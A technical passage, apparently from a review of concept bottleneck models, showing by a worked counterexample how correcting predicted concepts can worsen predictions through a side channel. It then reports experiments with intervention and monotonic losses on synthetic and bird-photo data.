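Before any correction, Ĉ ⊕ Z equals U, so the predictor always gets the large contribution right. When Ĉ is wrong, the prediction is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01.

Now a person replaces Ĉ with the true concept C and leaves Z alone. If Ĉ was already right, nothing changes. If it was wrong, Z still records a comparison with the old value, so the predictor gets U backwards:

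| C | U | Predicted concept | Z | True answer | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Every correction increases an error from 1 to 10, so the mean squared error rises a hundredfold, to 0.01 × 10² = 1.

The example still comes close to meeting both conditions. Localization holds exactly, because I(Y;Ĉ|Z) and I(Y;C) are both 1 bit. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the side channel supplies 0.92 bits of the 1 bit that the input can add to the true concept. Making mistakes rarer can make this shortfall arbitrarily small, while a larger b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

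### What each side has to assume

The proof shows that the two conditions are not enough. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded part of this, writing that no property of the concept values alone can ensure that corrections work, because their success also depends on how the final predictor uses those values. The construction also shows that a correction can make the result much worse instead of merely having no effect.

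The counterexample needs a final predictor trained on predicted concepts instead of corrected ones. Its intervention loss, the error after correction, is 1. A side channel that stored U would give the same error of 0.01 before correction and no error afterwards, so training with a strong intervention loss should favour storing U. The proof shows that a model with the harmful code can exist, which is enough to refute a guarantee. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find that code.

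The construction also assumes that the side channel Z stays fixed when the concept is corrected. If the model recomputed Z with the corrected concept, Z would become C ⊕ U, and the prediction would be exactly right. Whether an automatic update achieves this depends on what the model has learned. Ĉ and Z are independent across all inputs, so their overall covariance is zero, and an update based on it would leave Z unchanged. A penalty on their mutual information would also be zero.

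But for any one input, U has a fixed value. If U is 0, Z always equals the predicted concept, and if U is 1, it always equals the opposite. The residual stochastic model predicts a separate covariance for each input, so it could in principle learn a positive covariance in the first case and a negative one in the second. A correction would then move Z in the right direction. However, the paper introducing that model warns that it may learn very little covariance within individual inputs, in which case a correction would barely move Z.

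### Corrections made a few at a time

When a model has only one concept, a correction is either complete or absent. Real models can have hundreds of concepts, and people will usually check only a few. The intervention loss covers only the case where every concept has been corrected, so a model can do well in that case but badly when only some concepts have been corrected.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct and then one more. If the last correction increases the task loss, they penalize the increase:

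monotonic loss = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)]

They block this penalty from changing the concept predictions, so training can lower it only by changing the side channel or the final predictor. Otherwise, training might make the concept predictions less accurate to get smoother corrections.

The artificial data had five labelled concepts, so every possible order of corrections could be tested. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a point where the average loss was higher than at the start. This happened more often when the answer depended more on unlabelled factors, which is consistent with the setup, since the model then has more information to store in its side channel.

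For the bird photographs, they trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction:

| Training | Accuracy before corrections | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase in loss along the way | Orders with any increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra loss | 77.9% | +0.0198 | – | – |
| Intervention loss | 78.2% | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
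| Both losses | 78.1% | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The intervention loss made full correction helpful on average, but nine in ten orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to about half of orders and cut the largest increase by more than 90%. Accuracy hardly changed, but the concept predictions got slightly worse. Their mean squared error was 0.146 with both losses and 0.141 with neither.

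The 91.2% figure overstates the problem on this dataset, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss ever rises even slightly above its starting value, and the increases were small. But an average can hide serious harm to individual cases, like the rare mistakes in the construction. People also don't choose concepts at random. A doctor would probably start with the ones that look most important, and neither loss trains the model specifically for that order.

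Verghese and colleagues kept the side channel fixed during corrections, so their results don't show whether updating it would stop predictions from getting worse partway through. The tests of the residual stochastic model don't show this either, because they measure average accuracy as the share of corrected concepts grows, and that average can rise even if some orders of correction make predictions worse.
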